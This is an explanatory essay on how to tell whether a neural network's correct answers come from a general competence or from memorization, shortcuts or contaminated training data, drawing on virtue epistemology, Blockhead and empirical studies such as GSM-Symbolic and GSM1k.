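# How to tell whether a neural network's correct answer comes from a general competence

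## Competence, success and credit: the ideas the question rests on

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. An automatic process called training, rather than a programmer, changes these numbers little by little until the program gives good answers to a set of examples. Engineers know how they trained a network and can see what it outputs, but this isn't enough for them to know how it gets from a question to an answer. A correct answer can have several quite different explanations.

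Suppose engineers have trained a small network to add modulo 113. This works like addition on a clock with hours numbered 0 to 112, where the count returns to 0 when it reaches 113. Given 55 and 71, the network outputs 13, which is correct because 55 + 71 = 126 and 126 − 113 = 13.

The network may have stored the answer. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and if 55 and 71 came up in training, the network may simply reproduce what it stored for them. Such a *memorized answer* involves no computation that would help with 55 and 72. The network may instead have used a *heuristic*, a rule that is right over only part of the range, which happens to work for this pair. For example, "add the two numbers and subtract 113" correctly gives 13 here and works for all 6,328 pairs whose total is 113 or more, but it gives −63 for 20 and 30. The remaining possibility is a *generalizing algorithm*,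 a procedure that gives the right output for every pair, including pairs that never occurred in training. One such algorithm is to add the numbers and subtract 113 only when the total is at least 113, though the procedure inside a real network may look nothing like this. Real networks differ in this way, and a single network can change from one state to another. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a network that at first memorized its modular sums and later acquired a general algorithm.

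The output is 13 in every case. What differs is how much anyone may infer from it about the next sum.

### The archer

The terms for telling such cases apart come from virtue epistemology, an approach to the theory of knowledge that explains the merits of a belief by the believer's abilities or character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Virtue Epistemology* traces the contemporary movement to Ernest Sosa's work in the early 1980s. *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* dates his model of the archer to lectures from 2005 and a book from 2007.

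Sosa (2008), in *Knowing full well*, assesses an archer's shot in three ways. The shot is *accurate* if it hits the target. It is *adroit*, or competent, if it shows the archer's skill, even if it misses. It is *apt* if it is accurate because it is adroit.

A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt, as Sosa's case of the two gusts shows. A skilled archer releases an arrow well. A gust of wind pushes it off course, so that it would miss the target altogether, but a second gust happens to push it back, and it hits the bull's-eye. The shot is accurate. It is also adroit and shows the archer's competence, because the arrow's angle, direction and speed at release would have taken it to the bull's-eye in normal conditions. But its success doesn't show that competence, because the arrow hit by luck.

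In a sense, the hit still depends on the release. If the archer had aimed well to the left, the same two gusts would have carried the arrow somewhere else. So the "because" in "accurate because adroit" has to mean more than "would not have happened without". This matters later for experiments that break part of a network to see whether it still gives the same answer.

A shot can involve luck and still be apt. Pritchard (2009), in *Apt performance and epistemic value*, distinguishes luck that comes between the ability and the success, as the gusts do, from luck in the surroundings. Suppose an archer picks one target at random from a row, and every other target has a hidden force field that repels arrows. She could very easily have missed, but nothing interfered with the shot she took, so her hit is as much an achievement as it would have been on an ordinary range. (Pritchard uses the case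 against Sosa's further claim that knowledge is apt belief, arguing that someone who knows could not easily have been wrong. He and Sosa agree that the shot is apt.) Similarly, if a software fault garbles all but one of the queries sent to a network on a certain day, the network's answer to that one query can still be apt.

Sosa defines a competence, in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, as a disposition with a basis in the performer that would make success very likely in suitably normal conditions. According to Brogaard (2023), in *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Responsibility*, Sosa's recent work requires the skill itself, being in proper shape, and being well situated. A person with good eyesight still has the skill when asleep or in the dark, but can't use it to see anything. For a network, the basis would lie in the numbers that training has fixed, and the situation would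 include the form of the question.

Applied to answers, "accurate" means correct, "adroit" means that a competence was at work, and "apt" means that the answer is correct because that competence was at work. The memorized 13 is accurate but shows no competence at modular addition. The 13 from the rule "always take away 113" is accurate and shows a competence, but only for totals of 113 or more. The 13 from a full procedure is apt. An accurate answer can fail to be apt even when the network has the full procedure. As in the case of the gusts, the procedure could arrive at 13, a fault elsewhere in the network could shift the result to 14, and an unrelated fault could shift it back. In a less contrived case, the network might also have a stored entry for 55 and 71, and that entry alone might determine the output. The competence is then present, but the answer does not *manifest* it, since a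 success manifests a competence only when it happens because the competence was exercised.

Sosa uses "performance" broadly, so applying the word to a network need not be a category mistake. In his usage, bridges, thermostats, hearts and puppets all perform, well or badly, and we credit a puppet if its good performance "flows appropriately from its state and constitution". He denies that this makes the puppet an agent, since it has no reasons for what it does. Credit in this sense means that the performer's own competence chiefly explains its success, and it implies no praise for effort or good intentions.

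### Three questions about one answer

Someone who wants to know what the 13 is worth has three things to find out:

1. Does the network have the competence?
2. Did this answer come from it?
3. Does the competence explain the success well enough for the network to earn credit?

Whether the network has the competence is a question about many cases, including cases that nobody has tried. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that neither a single success nor a single failure establishes whether a capacity is present. For example, a network may give the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives, yet fail a test because it cannot put its answer into the required format. The contrast between competence and performance goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who uses the words slightly differently from Sosa. Chomsky uses "performance" for the way a capacity shows itself on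 an occasion, with all the interference of memory and attention, while Sosa uses it for any act or process that has an aim.

Whether the competence produced this answer depends on what happened inside the network on this one occasion. A perfect record on thousands of other pairs does not settle it, because the network could still have taken this answer from the stored entry for 55 and 71.

A correct answer can't always be credited to a competence, even when the competence helped produce it. Suppose a network's procedure narrows the 113 possible answers to ten, and the network then picks the correct one, 13, effectively at random. The procedure raised the chance of success from 1 in 113 to 1 in 10, and without it the network would probably have been wrong, but luck still explains most of the success. Philosophers have rival theories about how much of the explanation a competence must supply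 to get credit, and what kind of explanation it must be.

### Blockhead

Good behaviour, however much of it there is, may not settle even whether the competence is there. The best-known reason for doubt is an imaginary machine that Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) and that philosophers now call Blockhead. Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is nothing more than the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever someone types.

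Block imagines a huge team of programmers going through every sequence of sentences that a person could type in an hour. The number of sequences is enormous but finite. The programmers record on tape the ones that read as conversations in which at least one party always responds sensibly. When an interrogator types a sentence, a machine searches the tape for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types that conversation's second sentence. After the interrogator replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on until the hour is up. The machine therefore responds sensibly to whatever the interrogator types. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence on display belongs to the programmers.

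Block argues that a machine built by people can still have an intelligence of its own if it has general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, however it got them. This answers the objection that his view would deny intelligence to every machine, since people build them all. Any clever pun from the tape machine, by contrast, is one that some programmer already thought of. He compares the tape machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's play is brilliant, but it is no evidence of his intelligence because the moves are the grandmasters'.

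Block's conclusion is about intelligence, and it needs adjusting before it applies to competence. A table of all 12,769 entries for modular addition is easy to store and gives the right answer for every pair. If a competence is a disposition to succeed reliably over a stated range, then the table has one, and no test within the range could distinguish it from a procedure that adds. But if we delete the entry for 55 and 71, the table can't supply it from the other 12,768, because it doesn't compute anything. So correct answers over the whole range can establish a reliable disposition without establishing a competence *at adding*, which is what people usually mean when they say that a network can do sums.

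*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) proposes treating the Blockhead explanation of large language models as a null hypothesis, an account that stands until evidence overturns it. These models are the networks behind chatbots, and they learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Networks can memorize random labels for millions of examples, where there is no principle to learn. A language model's training text may also well contain the question a tester asks, in which case a correct answer is little evidence of understanding. Millière and Buckner nonetheless conclude that language models are more than Blockheads, since they also combine patterns from their training text into new outputs. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) also argues that table look-up cannot explain all of their behaviour. Both conclusions are about what such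 models can do in general, and they do not settle whether a given answer was memorized.

### Inside a network

To go further, we have to look inside the network. Its adjustable numbers are called *weights*. Engineers fit the weights to a *training set* of examples, then check how the network does on a *test set* of examples that were not used in the fitting.

A language model receives text as *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words, not always split in sensible places. Millière and Buckner note that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, took in 940 as a single token but split 941 into "9" and "41", which helps explain why such models struggled with long sums. A network gives each possible output a score, called a *logit*, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The modular addition network has 113 logits, one for each answer from 0 to 112, and its output is 13 when the logit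 for 13 is the highest.

A transformer, the design behind most language models, alternates two kinds of layer. *Attention layers* move information between positions in the input, so the model can connect the word "it" to the earlier word it refers to. *MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers* transform the information at each position separately. In the sum, attention could bring 55 and 71 together, and an MLP layer could then work on the combination. The numbers these components produce for a particular input are their *activations*, which change from one question to the next while the weights stay the same. A *circuit* is a subset of the components that together carry out a particular computation.

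Finding information in a network's activations is not enough to show that the network uses it. In the second part of their survey, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters into a pond: with the right instruments one might read the word off the ripples, but the pond does nothing with it. Researchers therefore test for use by intervening on the network, most simply through *ablation*, removing or neutralizing a component and observing what the network does without it. If the network no longer outputs 13, the answer depended on that component, but perhaps only as the archer's hit depended on the release. Removing a component can also disrupt unrelated computations, because a single component often serves several purposes.

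*Activation patching* is more precise. The researcher runs the network on "The capital of France is" and records its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", which yields "Berlin". The researcher then repeats the Germany run, but replaces one component's activation with its recorded value from the France run. If the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for "Berlin", that component carries information that affects the answer. For the sum, the researcher would record the activations for 55 and 71, whose answer is 13, and patch them one component at a time into a run on 55 and 72, whose answer is 14. If patching a component changes the answer from 14 to 13, that component matters. A component that held only the stored entry for 55 and 71 could produce the same change, so a researcher who wants to tell storage from a procedure has to repeat the test on many other pairs.

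## Stating which competence is claimed, and under what conditions

Repeating a test on many other pairs raises the question of which pairs to use. Someone who says that a network "can add" may mean that it can add two-digit numbers, numbers of any length, or numbers in any base. There are 90 × 90 = 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a network could store every answer. There are about 8.1 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than the number of weights in any network. A network could get every two-digit sum right and almost every ten-digit sum wrong, and whether it "can add" would then depend on what the speaker meant.

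### One process, many descriptions

Epistemologists call a version of this difficulty the *generality problem*. It arises for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) gives the example of Smith, who looks out of a window, sees a maple, and believes that there is a maple near the house. The events in her eyes and brain happened only once, and a single event has no success rate. Only a *type* of process has one, and Smith's process belongs to many types. She formed a belief by sight, which usually goes well. She also judged the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, in this case a windowpane, and judgments of that type usually go badly. Reliabilists have to say which type determines whether her belief is justified.

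Whether the rule "add the two numbers and subtract 113" is reliable also depends on the task claimed for it. It is wrong more than half the time as a way of adding modulo 113, but never wrong if the task is limited to pairs that total at least 113. Using it to get 13 from 55 and 71 could be described as an unreliable method for the first task or a reliable method for the second.

Conee and Feldman require a solution to be principled, which rules out picking a type case by case to get the desired verdict. They compare such picking to explaining horse races by saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins, then deciding what was suitable once the winner is known. They think the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak".

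Testers of networks can make the same mistake. Suppose a network gets 99% of two-digit sums right and 10% of five-digit sums. An admirer can say the claim was only ever about two-digit sums, and a critic can say that anything so bad at five digits was never adding. If both may choose the description after seeing the results, no result can prove either of them wrong. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, makes this point about a medical chatbot that looks up records. If we describe it as a system that answers medical questions reliably, we'll expect it to do well on questions that need a fresh measurement from the patient, where its records are no help. Reynolds concludes that the description has to be stated before anyone sees how the system does on new cases.

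A reliabilist needs one relevant type for each belief, while a tester has the advantage of being able to report separate success rates for several ranges of problems. But crediting a particular answer to a competence again requires choosing one range. For example, a mechanism that adds each column of digits but never carries gives the correct answer, 57, for 23 + 34. It does very well on sums that need no carry but poorly on two-digit sums in general.

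### Seat, shape and situation

A claim of competence needs to state conditions as well as a range of sums, because a network may succeed under some conditions and fail under others. Sosa's requirements of skill, shape and situation are a useful way to sort these conditions. He calls the three together a *complete competence*, and the skill alone its *seat*. A review of his textbook *Epistemology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of driving: the seat lies in the driver's brain, nervous system and body, the shape is her being awake, sober and alert, and the situation includes the road surface and the light. Gómez Alonso (2021) observes in *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences* that we can therefore both affirm and deny that a sleepy driver in a hurricane is competent, depending on whether we mean the skill alone or the complete competence.

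Sosa had people and other animals in mind. Carrying his scheme over to neural networks is only a proposal, but it could go like this:

- The seat would be the weights.
- The shape would be whatever has to be right for the weights to do their work on a given occasion: the format of the prompt (the text that the user gives the network), the way the numbers split into tokens, and room to reason, meaning whether the network may write out intermediate steps before it answers.
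- The situation would be the kind of input, such as two-digit sums in base ten rather than word problems or Roman numerals.

Buhr, Jansen and Kiesling argue in *Manifesting One's Competences Successfully and Aptly* that a drunk archer has not lost his skill, because he only has to sober up to shoot well again, whereas acquiring the skill took years of training. The same reasoning supports separating a network's prompt from its weights, since a new prompt takes seconds to write and leaves the weights unchanged. One could also count the prompt as part of the situation, because it comes from outside the network. The choice matters little as long as the claim of competence mentions the prompt.

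Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, draw a similar boundary. They identify a language model with the function that its weights compute. The tokenizer, the prompt and the method for choosing an output from the probabilities are background conditions, because researchers vary them between tests. Anything that stays fixed across all the tests may count as part of the model. Drawing this boundary helps when a language model runs inside other software, which *Agentic Large Language Models* calls a harness. If the harness passes every sum to a calculator, the model and harness together can add, but their correct answers are no evidence that the model can add by itself.

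With some kinds of help, it is harder to tell whether a success shows competence. Sosa denies that Lance Armstrong's drug-aided disposition to win races was a competence, but his reviewer doubts that enhancement alone rules it out. A prompt with three worked sums may only show the network what the user wants, but if the prompt contains the answer, the network has nothing left to compute.

Sosa holds that a community's interests select the shapes and situations that matter. We don't judge people's driving competence by how they would drive drunk or underwater, for example. For a network, the natural choice is the conditions in which people will use it. A full claim might read: "Given the question 'What is 23 + 34?', or the same question about any other two-digit numbers in base ten, this network gives the correct sum at least 99% of the time without writing out any steps." The claim includes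 a figure because, on Sosa's view, a disposition has to reach some threshold of reliability to count as a competence. An average score on a mixed set of questions leaves out most of these details. Voudouris (2026) likewise treats AI capabilities as dispositions, and argues that prevailing evaluation methods, including benchmark averages, fail to measure them.

### What it means for a model to try

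Harding and Sharadin argue that reliable success under some conditions is not enough to show that a model can do something, because the success may be a coincidence. They think most practitioners treat such success as sufficient. They imagine Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have memorized the label of every vase in the test, or he may be separating vases in good condition from battered ones, and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. Neither would show that he can detect forgeries. Similarly, if a user tells a language model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct output is no evidence that the model can add.

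Their alternative adapts an old idea about human abilities, that a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. On their analysis, a model can add if, under some set of background conditions, the following reliably holds: *if the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at adding, then the output is the correct sum*. They call being directed at a task "trying", but they don't mean that the model makes an effort or has a will.

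To find out whether a model is trying to add when given 23 + 34, the tester changes the question. Replacing 23 with 24 changes the sum, so the output should change. Replacing "+" with "plus" doesn't change the sum, so the output should stay at 57. A model instructed to always output 57 will fail the first check. A model instructed to output a random number between 50 and 60 may output 57 once, but will probably fail the second. The tester discards the outputs that fail either check and calculates how often the model is right on the rest. If few outputs remain, the success rate is weak evidence of whether the model can add.

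These checks don't catch every stored answer. A network with stored entries for both 23 + 34 and 24 + 34 outputs 57 and then 58, as an adder would. Harding and Sharadin accept that the tester must find changes for which the rival explanations predict different outputs, such as a change to a pair that was absent from training. They also accept that no behavioural test can separate two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour, and that researchers may then have to intervene on the model's internal states.

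Harding and Sharadin discuss a harder objection, about models that never try. Developers often train a language model further on people's preferences between its answers, partly to stop it from producing content such as hate speech. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training usually leaves the capability in place but makes the model less likely to try, which would explain why clever prompts can still bring the behaviour out. But suppose the training worked so well that no prompt could. We would want to say that the model had lost the ability, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried.

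Harding and Sharadin aren't sure that the conditional has a definite truth value in such a case, because their notion of trying requires so little. If it does have one, they would also require that some action be *practically available* to the model such that, if the model tried to do it, it would typically succeed at the task. An action is available to the extent that the model gives probability to outputs that count as performing it. This requirement deals with the imaginary case, but availability comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how unlikely an attempt can be before the model no longer counts as able.

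### Success without competence, and failure despite it

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Each can occur without the other, which they call a *double dissociation*. A student who cheats in an exam succeeds without competence, while one who knows the material but panics fails despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who study language models watch for success without competence but tend to overlook failure despite competence. They see this as a sign of *anthropocentric bias*, the habit of judging models by human standards without a good reason for applying them.

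One form of this bias is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of competence. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment by Hu and Frank on whether language models are sensitive to grammar. Asking a model which of two sentences is better English often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigned to sentences such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". The question demands an explicit judgment about grammar, which is a different task from being sensitive to it. In another case, people had outperformed models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

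Whether the model can write out intermediate steps can matter just as much. There are many step-by-step problems that a transformer cannot solve in a single pass but may solve with written steps. Adding long numbers with written steps and adding them without are therefore separate competences, even when the weights are the same.

Defenders of a model could use this to excuse any failure, since some condition is always less than ideal. Millière and Rathkopf propose that a failure does not count against the claimed competence if it is caused by parts of the system that do not contribute to its successes under favorable conditions. This is hard to establish from outside the system. The most convincing cases are those like Lampinen's, in which a researcher removed the suspected obstacle and the model then succeeded.

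The other form of the bias is to dismiss a success because the model didn't reach it the way a human would. Millière and Rathkopf reply that the generality of the method is what matters. A network with its own strange but general algorithm for addition is competent at addition, while one with a giant table of memorized sums is not, because it can't deal with a new sum. Harding and Sharadin give memorization more credit. If Kevin had memorized every Ming vase, they would say that he can detect forgeries. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a complete table of two-digit sums, like the full table of modular sums, supports the claim that a network answers reliably but not the claim that it has a method for adding.

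### Four explanations of the same correct sums

Suppose a network has answered a long list of two-digit sums correctly. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, name two common ways for a model to be right for the wrong reasons. Its training data may have contained the test questions, or it may exploit a surface regularity that happens to correlate with the right answers. Harding and Sharadin give the example of BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others largely because it accepted conclusions that shared enough words with the premises. A multiple-choice test of sums would contain such a regularity if the correct option were always the middle one. The network may also have a set of heuristics, such as adding the columns without carrying, or a generalizing algorithm.

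The table shows what we would expect under each explanation if training covered most two-digit pairs, no numbers with more than two digits, and only base ten. In base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, 27 + 35 is 63 rather than 62.

| Explanation | Unseen two-digit pairs | Longer numbers | Base 9 | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Mostly wrong | Wrong | Base-ten answers, from storage | Removing an entry costs that sum and spares the others |
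| Surface cue | Right until the tester shuffles the options, then at chance | Same as for unseen pairs | Same as for unseen pairs | Removing what reads the numbers changes nothing; removing what tracks the option's position ruins accuracy |
| Set of heuristics | Right where a rule fits, with errors in clusters, for example on sums with a carry | Worse, as more sums fall outside the rules | Right mainly where both bases give the same digits | Removing a rule harms the sums it covers and spares the others |
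| Generalizing algorithm | As accurate as on trained pairs | Right, if the procedure extends to further digits | Right, if the procedure can take the base into account; otherwise base-ten answers | Removing a step harms every sum that needs it, trained or unseen |

Testing a network on unseen pairs can reveal that it has stored answers, but a network that relies on the position of the options passes that test easily. Testing addition in base 9 is informative only for sums whose answers differ between base 9 and base ten, which excludes sums like 23 + 34 (57 in both). A wrong answer in base 9 counts against a claim that the network can add in any base, but not against a claim that it can add in base ten. Ablation can also mislead, because a component whose removal harms only the sums with a carry may be either a separate heuristic for those sums or the carrying step of a general algorithm.

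A network may combine memorized answers with a general algorithm. Millière and Rathkopf cite small networks in which memorized answers interfered with a general algorithm that was already in place, so even poor accuracy on unseen pairs doesn't prove that the algorithm is missing.

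## Checking whether the answer was already in the training data

Anyone who wants to test a network on unseen sums has to know which sums it has seen. This is easy for a small network, because the engineers put the training set together themselves. A large language model learns from trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the internet, and its developers often keep that text secret. Test questions can end up in the training text, a problem researchers call *contamination*.

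### Two definitions of memorization

Whether an answer is memorized, in the sense used so far, depends on what happens inside the network. Researchers who study memorization in large models mostly use definitions they can check without looking inside the network.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string of text as *extractable with k tokens of context* if the training data contains the string directly after some passage of k tokens, and the model outputs the string exactly when given that passage. The model must use greedy decoding, which means it always picks the most probable next token. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.

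This definition misses some stored text. Carlini and colleagues tested whether a model with 6 billion weights could reproduce the last 50 tokens of passages from its training data. It did so for 33% of the passages when given the preceding 50 tokens, and for 65% when given the preceding 450.

The definition also covers text that a model can produce without having stored it. If "23 + 34 = 57" occurs in the training data, then 57 is extractable from any model that can add. To see how common such cases were, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases, while a model of similar size that was trained on the passages completed 40%.

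Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that every claim of memorization needs a comparison with similar text that the model can't have seen, such as Wikipedia entries written after its training. The tester runs the same procedure on both. With 99 unseen passages as controls, the tester may call a passage memorized only if the model gives it a higher probability than any of the controls, which keeps the rate of false alarms to at most 1 in 100. The comparison matters most for short strings. OLMo 2 32B reproduced 10-token endings of unseen Wikipedia passages about 24% as often as endings from its training data. Answers to sums are even shorter, and a model that can add also gives high probability to the right answers of unseen sums, so 57 would not stand out from the controls.

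*Counterfactual memorization*, which Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) define in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, compares models instead of texts. For a training example x,

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x).

Researchers trained 400 small models on each of three datasets, giving each model a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had seen any given document and about 300 had not. Models trained on a recipe for pork and wonton soup predicted 58 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models that had not seen it. For a formulaic news item about stock options, the difference was 4 percentage points.

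By this measure, a model that can add has not memorized 23 + 34 = 57, because it would output 57 even if that example were removed from its training data. But a score can also be low because the training data contains many copies of the text. If we delete one web page that states 7 × 8 = 56, the model can still memorize the answer from other pages, so the score is close to zero, just as it would be if the model multiplied. The measure also requires training hundreds of models, which takes far too much compute when the models are large.

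### Searching the training text

The most direct check is to search the training data for runs of consecutive tokens, called *n-grams*, that also occur in the test. A match shows that the model had the opportunity to store the answer, but not that it stored or used it.

Contamination can raise scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two versions of one small model. One was further trained on 15,000 clean examples and averaged 42.5% on six tests. The other was further trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the tests, and averaged 53.3%.

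If the search finds nothing, that shows only that the training data lacks this wording. The data may still contain the same question in a paraphrase or in another language. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models can complete a text word for word even when an n-gram search counts it as absent.

When the training text is secret, a tester has to work from the model's outputs. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) proposes giving the model the beginning of a text, collecting many continuations, and measuring how much they overlap with the real one. High overlap suggests that the model trained on the text, but the tester still needs controls. Cooper and colleagues instead searched for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. With Llama 2 13B, they found one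 for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

### Changing the names and numbers

A tester can also change the question instead of examining the training data. GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 models. A model that had only stored the original answers would get the variants wrong.

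Most models did worse on the variants, though few did much worse. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, fell from 53% on the original questions to 41.4%, and Google's Gemma2-9b fell from 87% to 79.1%. OpenAI's GPT-4o hardly changed, going from 95% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation, and hypothesized that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

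Critics replied that most of these drops could be chance. A model that gets 80% of such questions right in the long run can easily score anywhere from 72% to 88% on a particular set of 100. In the ICLR Blogposts article *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov tested the published figures and found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, while one did significantly better. They found weak evidence of a general decline when they took several models together.

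They also argued that the variants were harder. In the one template they examined, the original question had a total of 62 toys, but the template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. They estimated that the larger numbers would lower one small model's chance of getting all three calculations right from 86.6% to 82.1%. That 4.5-point drop is most of the 5.9 points the model actually lost, but one template isn't enough to establish that the others had the same fault.

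Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the differences are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who truly understands a question and solves it once should solve it every time the names change, so we shouldn't model the answers as coin tosses. This standard for competence seems too strict, because someone competent can still make an occasional mistake.

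Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Eight showed a significant change. The variants contained larger numbers overall, and correcting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it could write a short program and have a computer run it, which suggests that its trouble was with arithmetic. For two other models, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except that the models were repeating patterns from training.

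A drop in accuracy on the variants is evidence of memorization only if they are as hard as the originals. If accuracy doesn't drop, the model can't have relied on stored answers, but it may have memorized the steps for solving that particular story. In the question about toys, the model is given the total and the numbers of three kinds, and has to find the number of the fourth. A model that has learned to add the three numbers and subtract the result from the total whenever it meets this story will solve all 50 variants, but may still fail on a new story that needs the same steps.

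### Writing new problems

Ruling out stored solutions as well requires writing new problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from any language model. They kept the set, called GSM1k, private.

The researchers took more care than most to make the new problems as hard as the old ones, matching the number of steps and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set may have been slightly easier.

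Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, with consistent drops in the Phi and Mistral families. The strongest models of the time did about equally well on the old and new problems. Even models whose scores dropped could solve many of the new problems. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower but still got more than half of them right. Its score on the old test was inflated, but most of its success did not depend on having seen the questions.

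A drop of this kind doesn't prove that the test leaked. Models that gave higher probability to the text of the old test tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One model with a large drop gave the old test fairly low probability. Developers can also inflate a score by collecting training problems that resemble the test, or by choosing the version of a model that does best on it.

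Good results on new problems are strong evidence that a model didn't memorize the answers, but only while the problems stay out of training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, and later models may be trained on it once it is released. Even a problem written last week may restate an old one.

### Tracing an answer to documents

All these checks are about whether a model *could* have stored an answer. Influence functions are a way to estimate which training documents actually contributed to a particular output. The underlying question is the one behind counterfactual memorization: how would the output change if a document had been missing from training? Instead of retraining the model, researchers estimate the effect with calculus:

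influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L(x, θ) is the model's error on document x, and f is the log-probability of the output. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training error. The product H⁻¹∇L estimates how the weights would shift if document x counted slightly more in training, and ∇f converts that shift into a change in the output's log-probability.

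Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this to two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 mathematical questions, for which the models wrote out their steps. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, slopes of lines, and simple equations. For every question, the researchers ranked 5 million training documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) by influence.

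A search of the 500 most influential documents found the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For mathematical questions, it found 7.4% of the answers for the smaller model and none for the larger.

The documents that influenced the models' answers to mathematics questions often showed a method. For the smaller model, a formula or code for calculating slopes was among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions, and for the larger model, for all 20. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, as we would expect if the model had learned a procedure that it applies to different numbers. For factual questions, the influential documents mostly differed from one question to the next.

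This is also the best evidence that a model can compute an answer even when the answer is in its training data. Ruis and colleagues found worked steps for 13 of the 20 two-step sums in a random part of the 5 million documents, but the documents containing them were not among the 500 most influential. A search for overlap would have counted these steps as contamination.

Ruis and colleagues describe their results as evidence, not proof. They sampled only a small part of the training data, so they may have missed documents containing the answers. They argue that this is unlikely to explain the pattern, since the influential documents were clearly relevant and the pattern was mostly absent for questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. They also left out the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The scores cover the whole written solution, so a page about slopes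 could have made the usual wording of a solution more probable without contributing to the calculation. Ruis and colleagues found that formatting accounts for some of the correlation.

### Unseen questions and shortcuts

An answer that was never in the training data may still come from a shortcut. For example, always subtracting 113 from the total gives the right answer to many sums modulo 113 that the network never trained on.

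Something similar can happen when training data contains paraphrases of test questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) estimates that they occur naturally at a rate of about 4 in 10,000 items. Training recent models on paraphrases of questions from MuSR, a reasoning test, at this rate raised their scores on other MuSR questions by 10 to 11 points. The models can't have memorized the answers to those other questions, but they may have learned something about how MuSR questions work that wouldn't help elsewhere.

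Mirzadeh and colleagues looked for a shortcut in school mathematics by adding an irrelevant clause to each problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and 88 on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. A model that uses every number in a problem will solve many ordinary school problems, including new ones, because they seldom contain irrelevant numbers. With the added clauses, GPT-4o scored 63.1%, and Phi-3-mini fell from 85% on the original questions to 18%. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that these drops are too large to be chance.

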